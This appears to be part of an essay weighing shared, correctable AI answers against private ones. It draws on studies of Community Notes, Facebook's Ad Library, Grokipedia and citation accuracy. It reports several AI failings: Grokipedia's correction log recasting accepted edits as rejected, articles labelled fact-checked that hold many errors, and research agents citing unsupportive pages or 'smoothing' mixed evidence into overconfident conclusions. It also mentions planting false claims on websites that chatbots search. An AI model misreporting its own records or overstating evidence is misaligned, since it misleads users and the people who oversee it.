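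X also has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Volunteers could in theory correct Grok's replies this way, but they rarely annotate replies of any kind. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts that users had asked Grok to check. Of these posts, 5,384 were replies, and only one of those replies had a displayed note.

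Notes were scarce on ordinary posts too. Among the other 29,294 posts, 15.6% had at least one note and 3.3% had a displayed one. Grok answered 30,390 requests about these posts, or about 31 for every post with a displayed note. Its median response time was under three minutes in Bobek and colleagues' data, while the first displayed note typically came 21 hours after the post. A rule that allowed chatbots to give only approved answers would therefore leave many people without an answer when they needed one. Paid pharmacists working through a list of common drug combinations could probably do better than volunteers who choose what to annotate, but they couldn't cover every question.

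An approval scheme for health answers should also confirm accurate claims, because a patient who wrongly doubts her prescription may stop taking a drug she needs. X doesn't display Community Notes confirming that a post is accurate, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them about the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Grok judged 51% of the posts to be true where it gave a clear verdict.

How easily raters agree seems to depend on the kind of error. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that AI-generated videos got their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, versus 9.1 hours for real videos with misleading captions. But raters reached agreement on 36% of the AI-generated videos and only 30% of the miscaptioned ones. The paper suggests that AI videos often contain visible flaws that are conclusive once someone points them out. For images, the difference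 was only about two percentage points. A wrong sentence about a drug has no visible flaw, so raters would have to rely on medical sources.

X has tried having AI draft Community Notes and people suggest improvements. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that these notes became more helpful as Grok revised them in response to suggestions, though not steadily. Yet only 1.8% reached the standard for display, compared with 9.0% of notes by human writers and 14.1% of notes by AI writers without this process, probably partly because they had too few raters. The median jointly written note had five raters, while the median human note had 23. People also have to approve an answer again each time it is revised, and only 41% of those who rated a first draft came back to rate the second. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because about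 three quarters of the posts with jointly written notes had attracted no other notes and may have been harder to judge.

### Which answers to publish

A rule that covers only high-stakes answers also needs a way to recognize them. Archives of political advertising have had a similar problem. Online advertisers can limit an ad to chosen groups, so a candidate may never see an attack on her and can't reply to it. In May 2018 Facebook opened its Ad Library, a searchable public archive of political ads. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that the library shows each ad, who paid for it and how much, how many people saw it, and those viewers' age, gender and location.

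The archive is useful for research. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) used it to collect 56,224 ads from 1,549 sponsors. But researchers who download records in bulk aren't typical users, so this isn't evidence that voters or rival candidates look things up there.

The archive is also incomplete, because it depends heavily on advertisers to declare that their ads are political. The Australian study cites an estimate that Meta, which owns Facebook, fails to detect 92.3% of undeclared political ads in the European Union. At that rate, the archive misses about 9% of political ads if one in ten is undeclared, and 46% if half are. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), a study of ads in Brazil, reports that ads appeared in the archive and disappeared from it every day, so researchers couldn't tell how many were missing.

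Facebook also made the opposite mistake. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), six people tried to place 238 ads on Facebook that had nothing to do with the 2018 US elections, including some for Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook blocked some of them under its rules for political ads. The researchers appealed two of the decisions, and Facebook reversed both.

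AI providers would find classification harder than Facebook did. An advertiser knows that an ad is political, but a patient who asks about two drugs doesn't label the question as high-stakes, and a novelist may ask the same thing. The provider could treat every question about drug interactions as high-stakes. This would include the novelist's question unnecessarily, but with a shared entry the only effect would be that the novelist gets a carefully checked answer. The policy would be much more intrusive if it made whole chats public.

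Even a complete archive may not show why a particular person got a particular message. *Theme Analysis of Political Facebook Ads in the 2021 Dutch General Election* (2022) describes the Ad Library as giving "only half the picture", because it shows roughly who saw an ad but not how Facebook chose them. Similarly, a public drug entry doesn't show why the system used it for one patient and not for another.

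### An encyclopedia that readers can't edit

Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, is a large-scale example of a shared text written by an AI system. Everyone who opens an article reads the same words. But readers can only suggest corrections, as *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains, and Grok decides whether to make them.

Grok initially reviewed suggested edits to Grokipedia quickly, with a median decision time of roughly three minutes in the first few months (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) counted 13,116 suggestions from 4,506 people in about the first four weeks. Columbia Journalism Review found that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and about two thirds of its own.

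On 24 April 2026, xAI stopped deciding on suggested edits to Grokipedia, without announcing it. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Several people had pointed out that SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June, which nobody disputed, but the SpaceX article still didn't mention it. DiResta and Robertson also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text of any of them. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that updates resumed in late September.

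During those five months, Grokipedia's readers could find and report errors, but nobody outside xAI could fix them. By contrast, when the program ClueBot NG broke down on Wikipedia, human editors took over its work, though more slowly. A rule requiring shared answers would therefore need a deadline for handling complaints, and perhaps a right for someone else to take over the text if the provider misses that deadline.

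Grokipedia's record of corrections was unreliable too. After a mass rewrite in March, its log listed as rejected many suggestions that Grok had earlier accepted. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of the ten suggestions from launch week had changed from approved to rejected, although their contents seemed to be in the article. DiResta and Robertson could detect these changes only because the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved the earlier records. A public correction history is more trustworthy if someone other than the author also keeps a copy.

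Adair, a journalism professor at Duke University, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Another article merged him with a minor-league baseball player of the same name. He found no errors in Wikipedia's article, though he thought it dwelt on trivial events. Grokipedia's article was eight times as long, but at its error rate, even an article as short as Wikipedia's would have had about four errors.

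Adair could easily spot the errors because he was the subject. The journalist Charlie Savage published a list of errors in an article about himself, and a volunteer offered to ask Grok to read the list and make the corrections. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) explains that anyone who wants a change has to "persuade the AI to change its mind".

### Whether the sources support the answer

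Source links seem like the least intrusive design, since the rest of the answer can stay private and personal. Many AI answers still don't have them. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Users also rarely open the links they get, and when they do, the page may not support the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and used a judging model to compare each cited sentence with its source. For OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time.

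The scoring was strict. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, and they counted a claim as unsupported when the judging model was uncertain. Some other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims, but also another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. These differences compound when an answer makes several claims. If each of five claims independently has a 94% chance of being supported, all five will be supported 73% of the time. At 77%, this falls to 27%.

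Citations got worse when Onweller and colleagues let models search more. Raising the limit on search tool calls from two to 150 reduced the share of supported citations from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a user would have had to read those pages to notice the decline.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary chats donated by 613 people and ran their own tests. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Many other claims were supported by another link in the same answer, or by a page the system had found but not cited. A user who checks only the nearest link would therefore think that some supported claims had no basis. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the system had found, and these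 were the least accurate.

An answer can also mislead when every link seems to support it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, describe "smoothing", in which a model turns mixed evidence into a conclusion that is too definite. A patient who read only the favorable source would find nothing wrong. In the study, an AI system searched the cited pages for evidence for and against each main conclusion, then rated how well the conclusion matched that evidence. It rated about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions as materially too strong, compared with about half of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

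Requiring only links would therefore achieve little. A better rule would require the exact passage that supports each claim. A program can check whether those words are on the page, and Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic already offers developers a tool that returns the exact place in a document. That check doesn't show whether the passage supports the claim. These studies used models to make that judgment, and a second model could make it before the user sees the answer. In Amani and colleagues' study, people agreed with the automated judgments 93% of the time. The second model would also have to consider evidence against the claim, or it would miss smoothing.

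The rule would also have to limit which sources count. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. If a chatbot cited one of Grokipedia's articles in July 2026, the user got a public source that nobody could correct. Grokipedia's sources are sometimes poor too. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found that 11.7% of its articles not marked as adaptations of Wikipedia cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects.

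### The case for personal answers

A standard answer fits some people badly. A dose that is safe for most patients may be too high for someone with weak kidneys. Error correction doesn't help that patient, because the text is already correct in general.

An approved text can cover different cases separately, but this quickly splits its readers into small groups. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient give 1,024 possible combinations. If 10,000 patients ask and the combinations are equally common, each version has about ten readers. If one reader in a thousand reports errors, a wrong version has about a 1% chance of ever being reported, which is hardly better than a private answer.

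This is a good reason to share the rules behind an answer rather than the finished answer. An entry on methotrexate and weak kidneys could be read by any patient with weak kidneys, whatever other drugs they take. The AI then combines the rules that apply in private. This step can go wrong, particularly if two rules conflict or three drugs together have an effect that no pair has.

A chatbot can personalize an answer without changing the facts. It can explain a drug interaction in Spanish, use simpler words, or begin with the part that worries the patient. But rewording can change the meaning, as when "do not take these together" becomes "it's usually best to avoid this combination". The provider could keep the most important sentence word for word and adapt the explanation around it.

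The British experiment with medical scenarios comes fairly close to a trial of tailored against standard advice. Chatbot users did no better than people who mostly searched the web or relied on their own knowledge, so tailoring had no visible benefit. But the comparison group didn't have an approved text written for the purpose, and the models were from 2024. A direct trial would randomly assign patients to receive a standard text, a tailored answer, or a tailored answer built on a standard entry, and measure how often they made the right decision.

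### Who controls the approved text

If an approved answer is wrong, it is wrong for everybody who gets it. In the earlier example with 10,000 readers, a shared page misled fewer people on average than private answers only because somebody corrected it. Requiring shared answers is therefore worthwhile only if somebody is also required to correct them.

Approved answers also go out of date. An official text that nobody had updated would have given Arizona voters the same outdated ballot deadline as most of the chatbots did. Each entry could have a named person responsible for it and a date for its next review. If that date passed without a review, the chatbot would have to warn users that the review was overdue. Entries on voting rules could expire after each election.

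Whoever writes the approved text has some control over what people believe. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, compared with about half of Democrats. Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most conservative politicians further right and those of the most liberal politicians further left. Republicans' biographies had no extra slant in races where Elon Musk's political group had spent money.

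This is a real objection to letting one company or government agency approve every answer. But a provider of private answers has the same power, and outsiders have a harder time measuring how the provider uses it. Posztos could compare the two encyclopedias because anyone can read both. Regulators could limit the author's power by accepting approved texts from several medical bodies and requiring chatbots to mention serious disagreements between them.

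Shared texts also attract people who want to manipulate them, because one successful change reaches every reader. The Tow Center found spam, vandalism and attempts at political bias among the suggestions to Grokipedia, alongside genuine corrections. A few people can also have a lot of influence. Thirteen users made 42.6% of all human suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's data, although many may have been useful. De and colleagues found that the people rating jointly written Community Notes had more polarized views than other raters, and that suggestions from the most partisan raters improved the notes less.

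A pharmacist could check each change to a drug entry before it takes effect. People can also manipulate private answers by planting a false claim on a website that chatbots search. A patient who gets the false claim in a private answer may have no way to trace it. If someone slips the same claim into a shared entry, the correction history shows when it appeared, and the next pharmacist who reads the entry can have it removed for everyone.
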